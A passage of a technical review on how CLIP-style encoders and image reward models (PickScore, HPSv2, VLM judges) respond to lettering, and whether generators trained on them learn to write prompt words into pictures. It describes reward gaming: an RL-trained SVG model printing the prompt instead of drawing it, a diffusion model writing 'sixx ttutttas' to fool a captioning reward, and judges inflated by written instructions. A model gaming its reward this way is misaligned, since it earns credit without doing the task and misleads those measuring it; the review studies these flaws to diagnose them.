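| Picture of a nonsense string to the typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Lettered photograph to the typed word | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |
| Lettered photograph to the same photograph without lettering | 90.0% | 1.2% | 97.8% |

An eighth of the dimensions in CLIP's vector match strings better than the full vector does, and they contain almost no information about objects. Removing the spelling information while keeping the object information works less well. It lowers scores on ordinary photographs by six points, and photographs with lettering still score ten points lower than ordinary ones, though part of that gap may come from letters covering the object.

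The original CLIP's results in the last two rows help to explain the apple example. The vector of a photograph with a word on it is usually enough to identify both the word and the same photograph without the word. So the vector contains both the object and the word, but a test that offers only "apple" and "iPod" forces a choice between them.

The matrices also worked on real photographs, although Materzyńska and colleagues had trained them only on digitally added text. On 180 photographs of objects with a misleading written word, discarding spelling information raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

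### The heads that carry the text

This method works on the finished vector and doesn't show where the network combines letters into a word. More recent studies look for that place in vision transformers, the type of image encoder that PickScore and HPSv2 use. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one by a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and becomes the vector for the whole picture. In every layer, several attention heads each take a weighted average over the patches, with weights that depend on the picture, and add the result to the class token.

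In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and ran the photographs through five OpenCLIP models. They trained two simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network and then rose abruptly, reaching over 99% at the last layer of every model.

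They then looked for the attention heads responsible. They added a word to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention to the image patches that fell on the word. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the rest. All were in the second half of the network, and the accuracy for the word began to rise only after these heads.

To test whether such heads cause the misreadings, Hufe and colleagues worked down the ranking, switching off a head's contribution to the class token whenever doing so helped the model recognise objects in photographs containing text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. They ended up switching off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 24 of 384 in ViT-H, the encoder size that PickScore and HPSv2 started from.

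| ViT-H accuracy | All heads on | 24 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ordinary photographs | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Objects in photographs with added words | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| Objects next to handwritten notes | 53.1% | 68.3% |
| Words cropped from photographs | 63.5% | 51.3% |

The result in the second row is partly due to selecting the heads with the same kind of picture. The handwritten notes come from a separate dataset, so the improvement on them is better evidence that these heads carry information about text in general. But ViT-H could still recognise about half of the cropped words without these heads, so other parts of the network must also help recognise words. ViT-B depended more on its eight heads. Without them, its accuracy on cropped words fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

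When a picture contains no text, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends mostly to the class token itself and adds little from the patches. When the picture contains text, its attention moves to the patches. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs also triggered the head, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. When Hufe and colleagues forced the selected heads to attend more to the class token, the written word influenced the answer less. Forcing the attention back to the patches increased the word's influence.

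Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that a head's attention to lettering doesn't establish what information the head extracts from the lettering. They broke each head's output down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. In some heads, most features respond to pictures that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. In others, a typical feature responds to pictures that share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

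Liu and colleagues use two measures to tell these heads apart. The first is the average cosine between the pictures that activate a feature, which should be low if the pictures share only some text. This is a rough guide, since CLIP's cosine itself responds to shared text. The second measure avoids the problem. If a head gives patch $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, and that patch contributes $g_j$ to a feature, then a small increase in the attention score of the patch changes the feature in proportion to

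$$a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

The result is positive when the patch contributes more than the weighted average. A reading head is one whose features get their largest positive values from patches with lettering. The heads are only partly specialised, because many fall between the extremes. Liu and colleagues leave those heads unclassified.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, applied this formula to random directions in each head's output instead of to learned features. Switching off the heads found this way also helped VLMs answer questions about pictures with misleading text, so some of the VLMs' errors start in the image encoder.

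All of this work concerns general-purpose encoders. Fine-tuning on human choices may have changed how much the reading heads contribute in PickScore or HPSv2.

### When the word wins

Westerhoff and colleagues ran the broadest test of how often models identify a written word instead of the object beside it, using photographs of objects next to sticky notes and 99 CLIP and SigLIP models. Handwritten words on the notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The same words in a digital font lowered it by 36 points, perhaps because print is easier to recognise than handwriting.

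Accuracy seems to fall as patches get smaller, presumably because smaller patches preserve more of the letters' detail. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, identified the object in 74.7% of photographs, compared with 69.2% for ViT-B/16, which uses 16-pixel patches. Most of the larger models, which use 14-pixel patches, scored 62% to 63%, though the largest reached 70.9%. The number of parameters showed no clear relation to the loss of accuracy.

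Tests of VLMs show that the object can often still be recovered from CLIP's encoding when CLIP itself chooses the word. The LLaVA models all use an OpenAI encoder that, on its own, chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs. When given the same choice between object and word, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA chose the object in about 58% of cases, and the 34-billion version did so in 84.9%. LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each image patch instead of CLIP's single summary vector, and a larger language model evidently makes better use of these patch vectors. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%, and newer models may well do better. A reward model built on a VLM, such as HPSv3, might therefore be harder to mislead than PickScore, but Westerhoff and colleagues did not test HPSv3's base model, Qwen2-VL.

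### Which words match best

Lin and colleagues tested which words CLIP matches most strongly. They rendered the 400,000 most frequent words in LAION-2B's captions, each in four colour schemes. They then repeated the test with words that appear in both a caption and its picture, and with two-word phrases.

Longer words got higher cosines. Lin and colleagues suggest that the way the text encoder splits words into pieces may make long words more distinctive. Rarer words also scored slightly higher than common ones, but this may be the same effect, since rare words tend to be longer. The most familiar words did not have the advantage we would expect if CLIP had simply memorised what common words look like. However, words that captions repeat from their pictures scored higher than caption words in general, so training on such words does seem to help.

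For two-word phrases, the cosine gradually fell once the text became very long. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP works word by word. They also suggest that it treats text as a "bag of words", a collection without order, but their evidence for this is indirect. The average cosine was 0.299 when they painted out only the words that a picture shared with its caption, and 0.297 when they painted out all the text. The unshared words therefore contributed very little, which is consistent with either a bag of words or a model that follows word order.

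In LAION-2B, the size of the lettering was only weakly related to the score. Large words did not usually score higher, and small ones could dominate the score. Yet in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, accuracy fell clearly as the sticky notes got bigger. The results may differ partly because LAION's CLIP filter had already removed the low-scoring pairs, which hides part of any relation between size and score. The tests also measure different things. A small word may be enough to match its caption if the letters are legible at CLIP's resolution, while a word that has to outweigh an object may benefit from every extra patch it covers.

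Lin and colleagues concluded that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text than OpenAI's CLIP, yet the sticky notes misled OpenAI's models more often. These findings are compatible for the same reason. Lin and colleagues based their conclusion on words on a blank background, and how strongly a model responds to a word alone doesn't determine how much weight it gives that word when the image also contains something else.

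### Reading or recognising shapes?

CLIP has some ability both to spell out unfamiliar words and to understand familiar ones. Given nonsense strings such as "vfnpcd", it matched most of them to their typed forms, which a model that had only memorised the appearance of whole words could not do. But the test is easier than it seems. Three letters can form 17,576 combinations, so recognising just the first three letters of a string narrows 20,000 random candidates down to one or two. The result shows that CLIP recognises some letters and their approximate positions, but not that it checks every letter.

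Single neurons also suggest that CLIP recognises spelling approximately. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to the ending "-ing", and responds more weakly the more letters differ from that ending. It still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated, so it can't be matching one fixed shape. The researchers compare such neurons to a child sounding out an unknown word. Another neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little besides their first letters, although Goh and colleagues can't rule out coincidence. The "Tamron" and "Tabor" feature looks like the same kind of confusion.

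CLIP's vector for a written word reflects both its meaning and its spelling. Goh and colleagues rendered words as pictures, subtracted the average vector, and listed each word's nearest neighbours. For "France" these included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Sans". For "xbox" they included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related in meaning, but also "Box" and "Lightbox", which are spelled similarly.

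One neuron in CLIP responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", so CLIP links some meanings across languages that use the Latin alphabet. It can also tell Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing apart, and these scripts activate neurons for the matching regions of the world. But Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. OpenAI had filtered the training data to English, so CLIP had few captions to learn these connections from.

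There is little evidence that CLIP recognises more than single words. In Radford and colleagues' test on film reviews rendered as images, CLIP's image features did about as well as a language model that ignores word order. A direct test would be to scramble the words of a phrase displayed in a picture and see whether the picture's cosine similarity with the original phrase falls.

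## Do CLIP-based scores rise when an image displays words from the prompt?

Plain CLIP scores rise on average when a picture displays words from the text it is scored against, and the rise is large compared with the differences people use the score to detect. The main evidence comes from web pictures. Lin and colleagues removed words from pictures in LAION-2B and rescored each picture with its original caption.

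### Painting out the words

The text-spotting program DeepSolo had already located the text in each picture. Lin and colleagues covered it by inpainting, which fills an area using the pixels around it. They made one version of each picture with all the text removed and another with only the words that also appear in the caption removed. Inpainting any part of a picture can lower its score by hiding something the caption mentions, so they also made a control version by inpainting areas matching the outlines of text from other pictures. They scored every version with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

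| Version of the picture | Average cosine with the caption |
|---|---|
| Never contained text | 0.3223 |
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| Words shared with the caption removed | 0.2993 |
| Random areas of the same kind removed | 0.3341 |
| All text removed | 0.2974 |
| Random areas of the same kind removed | 0.3260 |

Removing the shared words lowered the average by 0.037, whereas removing random areas of similar shape lowered it by 0.002. The difference, about 0.035, is an estimate of how much the words contributed. It may be slightly too low, because the random areas sometimes overlap the displayed words, which lowers the control's average too.

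At CLIP's multiplier of 100, a gap of this size matters a great deal:

$$e^{100\times(0.3341-0.2993)}=e^{3.48}\approx 32$$

If CLIP matched a caption to one of two pictures with these scores, the odds would be about 32 to 1 in favour of the one that displays the shared words. A Bradley-Terry reward model with the same scale and gap would predict that 97% of people choose that picture. This is only an illustration, because it treats two averages as the scores of a single pair. The effect and the odds would vary from picture to picture.

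Differences between generators are usually smaller than this gap. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists average CLIP scores for eleven differently trained versions of the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Converted to cosines, these averages run from about 0.295 to 0.310. The words in Lin and colleagues' pictures raised scores by more than twice that range, although the two studies may have used different CLIP models. If a generator gained 0.035 on one picture in five, its average would rise by 0.007, about half the range across the eleven versions.

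Displaying words from the prompt probably raises scores less for generated pictures than for web pictures. LAION's CLIP filter kept web pairs that passed because of their printed words, but removed pairs whose words lowered their scores below the threshold. Web captions also often repeat text shown in the picture, as with book covers, whereas a picture of a turtle already matches the prompt "a turtle", so adding the written word has less effect.

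The average scores fit this explanation. Pictures that lost all their text averaged 0.297, well below the 0.322 for pictures that never contained any, even though the inpainting itself did little harm. The captions of the pictures that lost their text were evidently largely about that text.

Displayed text doesn't always raise the score. Some pictures, including one of a bag with the name "EMILY" and one with a watermark, scored higher after Lin and colleagues removed the text. Such words have little to do with what the caption describes, and they seem to distract the encoder. But in most of the 100 groups of similar-looking pictures, the ones with text scored higher on average than the ones without, so the advantage wasn't limited to posters and book covers.

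### Pictures that show only a word

Lin and colleagues' images of single words on blank backgrounds show how well a word scores without any picture around it, which removing words from a picture does not show. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave these images an average cosine similarity of 0.317 with the typed word, close to the 0.322 it gave LAION-2B's text-free pictures with their real captions.

A blank card with a word on it scores almost as high against that word as an ordinary web picture does against its caption. The cards' scores had a standard deviation of 0.030, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, more than 40% of the cards scored above the average for the text-free pictures. Those pictures had also passed LAION's filter, so random web pictures would have a lower average.

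The comparison isn't exact, because the cards' texts were single words and the pictures' captions were mostly longer. A long caption usually contains details that the picture doesn't show, which may lower its cosine similarity to the picture. A fairer comparison would score a card with the word "turtle" and a photograph of a turtle against the same short prompt.

Lin and colleagues don't give the OpenCLIP model's average for the text-free pictures, so its higher average for the cards, 0.368, can't be compared with 0.322. The model was also a ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the encoder inside PickScore.

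### Scrambled labels in scientific figures

Both of these tests used text that people or a simple program had put in the picture. *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the outputs of generators. Its models receive a caption and write a program in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in scientific papers. The paper scored the outputs with CLIPScore, using a SigLIP encoder in place of CLIP.

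Belouadi and colleagues compared two models that write programs to draw figures from captions. AutomaTikZ v2 (LLM) takes the caption directly as text. TikZero first converts the caption into features like those an image encoder would produce for a matching figure, then writes the program from these features, which makes it harder to copy the caption's exact words. AutomaTikZ v2 got the higher CLIPScore, and they suspected this was because it copied parts of the caption into its figures.

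To check, they replaced every letter displayed in the figures with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The label "turtle" would become "ghegyr". The lines, shapes, layout and amount of text stay the same, but the text no longer matches the caption. They then scored the figures again.

| Source of the figures | Original score × 100 | Score with changed letters × 100 | Share kept |
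|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (LLM) | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| Idefics 3 (8B) | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
| TikZero (MSE) | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero (Cos) | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |

AutomaTikZ v2 fell from 15.8 to 8.0 and TikZero (MSE) from 10.6 to 8.2, so AutomaTikZ v2 lost its lead. TikZero (MSE) ended only 0.2 ahead, and the other version of TikZero, trained with a different loss, stayed behind AutomaTikZ v2. The reversal was clearer for Idefics 3, a general-purpose chatbot, which started well above both versions of TikZero and ended well below them. The three strongest systems kept their order.

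A low share doesn't prove that a system copied words it should have left out. Figures drawn by people kept 50.8% of their score, almost the same share as AutomaTikZ v2's figures. A scientific figure needs labels, and good labels often use the same terms as the caption. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, whose figures kept a smaller share than the human ones, may copy too much, but labels more complete than a human author would bother to make could produce the same result.

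People also gave some credit for the text. Annotators compared figures from four of the systems, including AutomaTikZ v2 and TikZero (Cos), on 100 test examples. On a scale from -1 to 1, they rated AutomaTikZ v2's figures slightly closer to the caption than TikZero's (-0.18 against -0.25). Belouadi and colleagues calculate that this gap was 40% smaller than the CLIPScores implied. When annotators judged similarity to the original figure instead, they rated TikZero's figures much closer (-0.02 against -0.26).

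The size of the falls is hard to interpret. The changed letters form nonsense words, which might interfere with the encoding as a watermark would, and the test had no version with blank labels to separate this from the loss of matching words. The percentages also treat a cosine of zero as no match at all, although encoders differ in the cosine they give unrelated pairs. Still, the result extends the effect to SigLIP. In the sticky-note tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, SigLIP models mostly chose the object over a misleading word, so an encoder that is rarely misled by a wrong word can evidently still score an image much higher for displaying matching words.

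### Does training on human choices keep the effect?

The preference training behind PickScore and HPSv2 may have preserved, weakened or even strengthened CLIP's response to displayed words.

The small amount of fine-tuning suggests that PickScore keeps CLIP's tendency to favour pictures that display words from the prompt. PickScore was fine-tuned on only about one comparison for every 4,000 captioned pictures in LAION-2B, and fine-tuning this brief usually leaves much of what a network has learned in place, particularly where the new examples have no bearing on it. The same argument applies to ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, because BLIP also learns to recognise text from captions that repeat the words shown in a picture.

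Ma and colleagues point out that developers trained the earlier preference models mainly on pictures from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Nobody seems to have counted how many prompt words these training pictures display, but Wang and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They sorted the 2,048 prompts of the PickScore benchmark by whether the described scene should contain text, and generated three pictures per prompt with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They then used an OCR program to look for prompt words in the pictures, counting a match when it found two neighbouring content words or any six matching characters in a row.

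| Prompts | Number of prompts | Pictures | Pictures that display prompt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text expected | 1,633 | 4,899 | 21 |
| Name an object that bears text | 128 | 384 | 54 |
| Describe a scene where text is typical | 193 | 579 | 2 |
| Specify the text | 94 | 282 | 126 |

If PickScore's training data had the same mix and the two pictures in each comparison were independent, exactly one picture would display unrequested prompt words in about 3,500 of the 512,000 comparisons used for fine-tuning. In about 11,600, exactly one picture would display words that the prompt did request, and users would presumably tend to choose that one. These estimates are crude, and the older generators behind PickScore's data were probably worse at spelling. But they suggest that users may favour a picture for displaying prompt words more often than they reject one for it. To score both cases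 correctly, the reward model would have to distinguish prompts that request lettering from prompts that don't.

However, rare examples can have a strong influence if the model gets them badly wrong. Take two pictures that differ only in an unrequested prompt word, and let $b$ be the amount that the word adds to the reward model's score. The model predicts that a share $\sigma(b)=1/(1+e^{-b})$ of users will choose the lettered picture. If the true share is $q$, the slope of the average training loss with respect to $b$ is

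$$\frac{dL}{db}=\sigma(b)-q$$

With the gap from Lin and colleagues' test, $b$ would start at about 3.5 and the predicted share at 97%. If only 30% of users chose the lettered picture, the slope would be 0.67. A comparison in which the model predicts 60% and the true share is 70% has a slope of only 0.10, in the opposite direction, so each lettered pair would push the score almost seven times as hard. With enough such pairs, $b$ would settle at $\log(0.3/0.7)$, or about -0.85, and displaying the word would lower the picture's score.

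Fine-tuning can make such corrections because it can change every weight in the encoder. What people prefer is still an open question. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction for PickScore's data: "Click the image you personally prefer." Some users would dislike a stray word in the sky, while others might like a picture that looks like a poster.

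Mannering and colleagues also provide the best evidence that training on human choices can change what an encoder rewards. They used an image-editing model to vary 40 attributes, one at a time and at four strengths each, in 100 photographs of faces. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the strength of each edit.

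Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute with scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and HPSv3 (0.49 to 0.68), but it wasn't among CLIP's top five. Lipstick correlated negatively with CLIP's score (-0.31) but positively with PickScore's (0.51). Bushy eyebrows correlated positively with the scores of both CLIP (0.33) and HPSv2.1 (0.48), so some of CLIP's tendencies seem to persist or even grow stronger in reward models.

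This comparison is imperfect because Mannering and colleagues use OpenAI's CLIP as their control, whereas PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Some of the differences may therefore have existed before the preference training. A model can also learn to favour attractiveness much more easily than lettering, because attractiveness can vary in any pair of pictures that show people, while stray prompt words appear in far fewer pairs. In a separate study, 47 participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive as better pictures.

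Another comparison, by Eyring and colleagues, keeps encoder size constant because its CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 all use a ViT-H/14 encoder. The researchers optimised the starting noise of the generator SD-Turbo for one score at a time. They then measured how often objects had the right colours, and how attractive the pictures were according to a separate aesthetic predictor.

| Score used for optimisation | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic score |
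|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.647 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.752 |

All three scores improved colour accuracy by a similar amount, but the CLIP score made the pictures less attractive, while PickScore and HPSv2 made them more attractive. Preference training seems to have changed how PickScore and HPSv2 rate a picture's appearance more than how well they match pictures with prompts. CLIP's response to displayed words is a kind of matching, so it could well have survived this training. However, the test doesn't measure this, and a change in how the encoders handle lettering would hardly affect colour accuracy or attractiveness.

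PickScore and HPSv2 have probably kept at least part of the effect, because the relevant comparisons were likely scarce and many of them would have rewarded displayed prompt words. This argument is weaker for MPS, whose annotators had to watch for redundant content and whose design masks some prompt words. It applies least to HPSv3, which doesn't use CLIP. These arguments don't show how large the effect is in any of the models.

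### Tests with added words

Apparently no one has published a test that adds prompt words to a picture and compares its PickScore, HPSv2, MPS, ImageReward or HPSv3 scores before and after. Hong and colleagues studied the flaws of widely used image rewards and found that they all fail to penalise malformed structures. Their list of failures doesn't include displayed text, as Wang and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues count prompt words and report PickScores side by side for generators trained on several goals at once, but they don't score the same picture with and without the words.

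The closest test is of general-purpose VLMs acting as judges. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated 500 pictures with DALL-E 3, first changing some details of the instructions so that many pictures didn't match the original instruction. For example, a picture might show four flamingos where the original instruction asked for three. VLMs then rated how well each picture matched the original instruction, before and after various edits.

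In one edit, the researchers wrote a keyword from the instruction on the picture. In another, they wrote the whole instruction, and in a third, they wrote the words "Reference Image", which are unrelated to what the picture should show. The table gives the change in the average score across four kinds of picture: people, animals, illustrations and indoor scenes. The last column is for pictures that the researchers only brightened.

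| Judge | Keyword | Whole instruction | "Reference Image" | Brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +3% | +7% | +2% | +4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +7% | +6% | +2% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | +5% | +22% | -4% | +3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5% | +8% | 0% | +3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +19% | +78% | +21% | +10% |

Relevant words raised the scores from Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, but irrelevant words didn't. We would expect this if the judges scored images higher when the displayed words matched the instruction. For LLaVA-1.5, which uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, "Reference Image" raised the score as much as the keyword did, though the whole instruction had a far larger effect. But "Reference Image" isn't neutral, because a judge may treat it as a sign that the picture is a model answer.

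A single keyword had a modest effect in the newer models, and brightening the picture raised GPT-4.1's score more, so the word may not explain the whole rise. We can also infer little about HPSv3 from these results, even though it too uses a Qwen model, because its developers trained it on people's choices to output a score directly, while Hwang and colleagues' judges wrote their ratings in answer to a question.

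A direct test of the reward models would need similar controls. It could start with a generated picture of a turtle on a beach, the prompt "a turtle on a beach", and four altered copies. In each copy, a plain patch covers the same part of the sky. The first patch stays blank, and the others carry the prompt word "turtle", an unrelated word such as "pencil" and a misspelling such as "tutrle". If $s$ is the reward model's score with the same prompt throughout, the total effect of adding the prompt word splits into three parts:

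$$s_{\text{turtle}}-s_{\text{original}}=(s_{\text{turtle}}-s_{\text{pencil}})+(s_{\text{pencil}}-s_{\text{blank}})+(s_{\text{blank}}-s_{\text{original}})$$

The first part is the credit for matching the prompt. The second is the effect of having any lettering, which might be negative if users disliked text. The third is the effect of covering some of the sky. The misspelt copy would show how much of the credit depends on correct spelling, which would help determine whether these rewards favour legible text.

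Longer words tend to get higher cosine similarities, so the prompt word and the unrelated word should be the same length. Using each word in both roles would be better still, for example with "turtle" as the unrelated word on pictures of pencils. The lettering should also vary in size, position and font, because a result for one large printed word may not hold for a small sign in the background.

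Researchers could test what preference training changed by scoring the same pictures with the unmodified ViT-H/14, PickScore and HPSv2. Raw scores aren't comparable across models, so they would need to divide each difference by the typical spread of that model's scores among plain pictures for the same prompt. If the first part of the equation were as large for PickScore as for the unmodified encoder on this scale, fine-tuning would not have weakened the effect.

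People should choose between the same copies, because a higher score for the lettered copy is an error only if people don't prefer it too. Some prompts should ask for the word, such as "a turtle on a beach with a sign that reads TURTLE". A good reward model would score the lettered copy higher for those prompts, and lower or the same for prompts that don't ask for text.

The test could also include a picture of an empty beach with the word "turtle" in the sky. If that picture outscored a picture of a turtle with no text, a generator could earn the reward without drawing the animal.

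## Do generators trained on these rewards start writing prompt words?

Some generators do, but the cause is clear only in the simplest cases. When a program adjusts a picture directly to raise its CLIP score, the picture often spells the prompt word, and one model that learned to draw from a CLIP-based reward began writing its prompts in its pictures. Diffusion models also display more prompt words after training that includes PickScore, but that training also rewarded correctly written text, so PickScore may not be the cause.

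### Adjusting pictures to raise the CLIP score

Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures with VQGAN, a network that turns a code into an image. Their program starts from a random code and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the CLIP score, which is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt. VQGAN does not take the prompt as input, so only this score connects the picture to the text.

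The prompts were single words or strings. For "peas" and "police", the pictures showed the thing and letters from its name. Lettering was more common for nonsense strings such as "wcpinc", which don't describe anything VQGAN could draw.

To find out whether CLIP's spelling ability caused the lettering, Materzyńska and colleagues repeated the procedure with the matrices they had trained to keep or discard spelling information. With each version of the score, they made 1,000 pictures for real words and 1,000 for nonsense strings, then ran OCR on them. They counted a picture as lettered if a detected word covered more than 10% of its area and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

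The original CLIP score produced pictures with lettering about 29 percentage points more often than the score without spelling. The score that kept only spelling produced them about 25 points more often than the original score and about 55 points more often than the score without spelling. The differences were larger for real words than for nonsense words.

This is the clearest evidence that a CLIP score's sensitivity to spelling causes words to appear in pictures, because the generator and the prompts stayed the same. However, two matching letters is a weak criterion, and a one-word prompt gives the program little else to draw. The procedure also changes one picture at a time, so it can't show whether a generator would learn to keep adding words.

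### Two cases from reinforcement learning

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model that draws by writing code started writing prompt words in its pictures. They trained Qwen3-8B to turn captions into SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. A renderer turned each program into a picture. The reward combined the CLIP cosine similarity between the picture and the caption with a rating from a vision-language model.

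SVG also has a command for placing text. The model learned to raise the CLIP-based reward by using this command to print the exact prompt instead of drawing the scene. Rodriguez and colleagues call this a "text-in-image hack", and they stopped it by removing text elements.

Adding words to an image is unusually easy in SVG because one line of code produces a correctly spelled caption, whereas a drawing of a turtle needs many shapes. A diffusion model has to form every letter from pixels, and older ones spell badly, but even a rough attempt at a word may earn a reward.

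In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards. For one of them, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore checked how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. Wang and colleagues report that one of the resulting pictures showed eight turtles with the string "sixx ttutttas" printed over them.

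The prompt presumably asked for six turtles. If LLaVA read the string as "six turtles" and repeated it in its description, the picture would have earned a high reward despite showing the wrong number of animals. LLaVA uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, but this reward isn't a CLIP score. The same weakness could affect any reward model that can read text in images. One picture doesn't show how often the trained generator wrote such strings.

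### How training can amplify lettering

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a generator already produces at least occasionally. Before this training, Black and colleagues' generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike". They point out that training on this prompt alone would probably not have helped, because no picture would have earned the reward. The generator improved on it only by transferring what it had learned from other prompts.

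The same applies to lettering. Rodriguez and colleagues used GRPO, a method that generates a group of $G$ outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 24 pictures would all get the same reward, except that one displays a prompt word, which adds $b$ to its score. Its advantage is $\frac{23}{24}b$, and each of the others gets $-\frac{1}{24}b$. After the update, the generator is a little more likely to display the word. If none of the 24 pictures displays a prompt word, the generator gets no reward from that group for writing one.

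Wang and colleagues tested the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts where they expected no text, and 0.4% of its pictures displayed words from the prompt. At that rate, about one in ten groups of 24 pictures would contain such a picture. The true figure depends on the prompt, since some produce lettering far more often than others.

Generators can also produce a lot of unrequested text before any reward training. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 23.7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for one prompt, a photo of a human, counted as faulty. The faults included prominent text and text in place of the person.

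### Counting prompt words before and after training

Wang and colleagues measured how much training a generator on several rewards changes this. They tested two families of published models, DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD, based on the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev.

Both families start by training copies of the generator, called experts, on one reward each. The rewards include PickScore, an OCR reward for writing the requested text correctly, and GenEval, which uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present. A new copy of the generator, the student, then learns from the experts. The student generates its own pictures, and at each denoising step an expert computes the step it would have taken from the same unfinished picture. Training moves the student's step towards the expert's.

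The main test repeats the count for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the trained models. It covers the 1,633 PickScore prompts where Wang and colleagues expected no text, with 4,899 pictures per model. Their six-character rule misses some copied words, since "turtle" is just long enough to count on its own but "cat" is too short.

| Generator | Pictures with any text | Pictures with prompt words | Prompt words as a share of pictures with text | Average PickScore |
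|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, original | 166 | 21 | 13% | 21.8 |
| SD3.5 Medium, fine-tuned for GenEval | 283 | 40 | 14% | 21.8 |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-OPD | 238 | 66 | 28% | 22.7 |
| SD3.5 Medium, DiffusionOPD | 699 | 218 | 31% | 23.7 |
| SD3.5 Medium, StepX-OPD | 304 | 94 | 31% | 23.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 177 | 8 | 5% | 21.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD | 276 | 54 | 20% | 23.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionOPD | 266 | 44 | 17% | 23.6 |

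With DiffusionOPD, the count for Stable Diffusion rose from 21 pictures (0.4%) to 218 (4.4%), and the count for FLUX.1-dev rose from 8 to 44. StepX-OPD, Wang and colleagues' own model, learned from DiffusionOPD's experts but generates a picture in four steps instead of forty.

After training with DiffusionOPD, Stable Diffusion made about four times as many pictures with any text, and the share of those pictures that contained prompt words grew two and a half times. For FLUX.1-dev, most of the increase in pictures with prompt words came from growth in that share. Better spelling may explain part of the increase, because a generator that used to write "tutrle" and now writes "turtle" produces more pictures with prompt words without writing more often. Wang and colleagues also detected the text with the same OCR service that supplied the training reward, so the models may have learned letter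 shapes that this service reads easily.

The rate of prompt words also rose in the other three groups of PickScore prompts:

| Generator | No text expected | Object that bears text | Scene where text is typical | Text specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, original | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.3% | 44.7% |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-OPD | 1.3% | 20.1% | 1.9% | 55.0% |
| SD3.5 Medium, DiffusionOPD | 4.4% | 46.4% | 7.6% | 56.4% |
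| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 40.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD | 1.1% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 46.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionOPD | 0.9% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 47.2% |

Not all of these words are mistakes. If a prompt mentions a book without giving its title, the generator has to put something on the cover, and words from the prompt may be a sensible choice.

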